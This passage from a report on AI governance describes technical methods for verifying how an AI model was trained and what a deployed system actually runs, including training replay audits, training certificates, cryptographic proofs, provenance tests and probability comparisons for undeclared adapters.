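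Users rarely correct these gaps. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that people verify a base model mostly by its metadata and reputation, not by technical inspection. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool could automatically check the claimed base model of each newly uploaded model, but the uploader would still have to list the adapters and specialists in a merge.

### Proving how someone trained the weights

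An inspector can check an adapter's training most directly by repeating part of it, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests for declared runs in general. This can verify practically every property of a run, because the developer supplies the full record. The paper also suggests having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which would help inspectors check that the record matches what the chips computed. It rates this as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

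Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested a way to check an adapter's training by repeating parts of it. The trainer saves the complete state of training every few steps, including the adapter's weights, the optimizer's internal values and the position in the data. The trainer then seals these records with cryptographic hashes, which make later edits detectable. The inspector chooses which steps to check only after the records are sealed, then restores the last saved state before each chosen step, repeats the training from there and compares the results. On models of 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched to the last bit.

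Suppose k of a run's N steps don't match the declaration and the inspector checks s steps at random. The chance of choosing at least one of the wrong steps is

1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With ten checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5% if one step is wrong and 41% if ten are. If a developer declared an agentic run as ordinary training on text, every step would be wrong, and a single check should reveal it.

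The main drawback is that training has to be exactly repeatable, which made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower, depending on text length. The inspector also needs the same type of chip and the same software. A successful audit covers only the parts of the run that the inspector checked. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

Other projects depend less on matching hardware. *OVIG* (2026) allows for the small differences that arise when honest parties repeat the same training on different chips. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose entire pretraining run anyone can check, step by step, even on an ordinary computer. Making every operation repeatable made the core matrix calculations several times slower, which is partly why the team trained the model on about a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B.

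*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that creates a certificate during training. At every update, the system records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and it repeats a small random share of the updates as a check. An inspector with the starting weights can then verify an unbroken chain to the final model and check whether particular data was used. On a 2-billion-weight model, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

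A chain of this kind would fill the gap left by recomputing a merge. The inspector would need one certificate for the base model and one for each adapter, and recomputing the merge would connect them to the deployed weights. This would verify the model's lineage, but so far researchers have only demonstrated the parts separately.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle establish the same facts without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes adapters as a natural starting point because the large base model stays fixed. But *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to use for routine training of large models.

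An inspector also needs to know what a proof certifies. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that a model reaches a claimed score on chosen text, but not which training steps produced the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead ties the proof to data that the trainer commits to before training begins. The early commitment matters because statistical tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether a particular record was in its training data.

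### Extending the proofs to reinforcement learning

The weight updates in agentic reinforcement learning are no harder to check than those in supervised training. Once the attempts and their scores exist, updating the weights is an ordinary calculation that an inspector can repeat. Liu and Sharma say their method works for any self-contained update rule, though their experiments cover pretraining. The inspector could also tell from the update rule that the training used rewards.

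It is harder to check where the attempts and scores came from. For the Lisbon booking, the inspector would have to restore the simulated apps to their starting state, reproduce the model's random choices and run the program that checks the result. If an agent practiced on live websites, the pages may have changed since, so the inspector would have to rely on saved copies of what the agent saw.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning directly. Its system replays each step in the environment from a recorded random seed and requires an exact match. It also keeps a chain of hashes covering the environment's steps and the weight updates. According to the paper, this record doesn't certify the original training process, the optimizer's state or the random-number generator. There is little evidence yet on whether such a system would work for a large language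 model that uses many tools.

Developers already collect much of the information an inspector would want. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes extracting a record of each training session with every tool result, reward and error. Every one to three days, the developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments, looking for failures and suspicious scores. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the agent's work and checked what it did. An inspector who saw such records would immediately recognize agentic training, but would still need to connect those records to the final weights.

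### Inspecting the running system

A separate adapter leaves the base file unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from that file's matching hash what the operator runs alongside it. An adapter's name doesn't identify its weights either. A side model may run on another company's servers and leave no weights on the inspected machine.

The inspector therefore needs a list of every model and adapter the system can use, with file hashes, and the software settings that determine when the system uses each one. For outside models, the list must also include the service and, if the provider discloses it, the exact version. Logs from normal use would show whether customers get the same system the inspector saw.

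Ogawa and colleagues' measurements suggest another check. For a fixed text, the probabilities that a model assigns to each token don't depend on random sampling. An inspector could calculate them from the declared weights on a trusted computer and compare them with those from the running system. An undeclared adapter would usually change some of them. The comparison would have to allow for rounding differences between machines, and the service would have to make the probabilities available. The check would cover only the requests the inspector sent. If the system uses its booking adapter only for travel requests, a test about geography would not detect it.

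An inspector who sees only ordinary outputs could still try to identify the base model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives two models many random prompts and tests whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. The test relies on fine-tuning leaving much of a model's behavior unchanged, so a match with the declared base model doesn't show that the inspected model is running without an adapter.

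Cryptographic proofs of a model's outputs would be stronger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that prove a committed model produced a given output from a given input, some of which cover a whole generated response at once. The commitment would have to include any adapter, and a proof about one model's response wouldn't cover an orchestrator that selected its prompts.

The inspector should also test the whole system on agent tasks, with the same tools, adapters and side models that users get. A high score shows agentic skill even if the inspector can't trace where it came from. A low score is weaker evidence that the skill is absent, as with tests of the base model alone. The operator can also change the system after the test.
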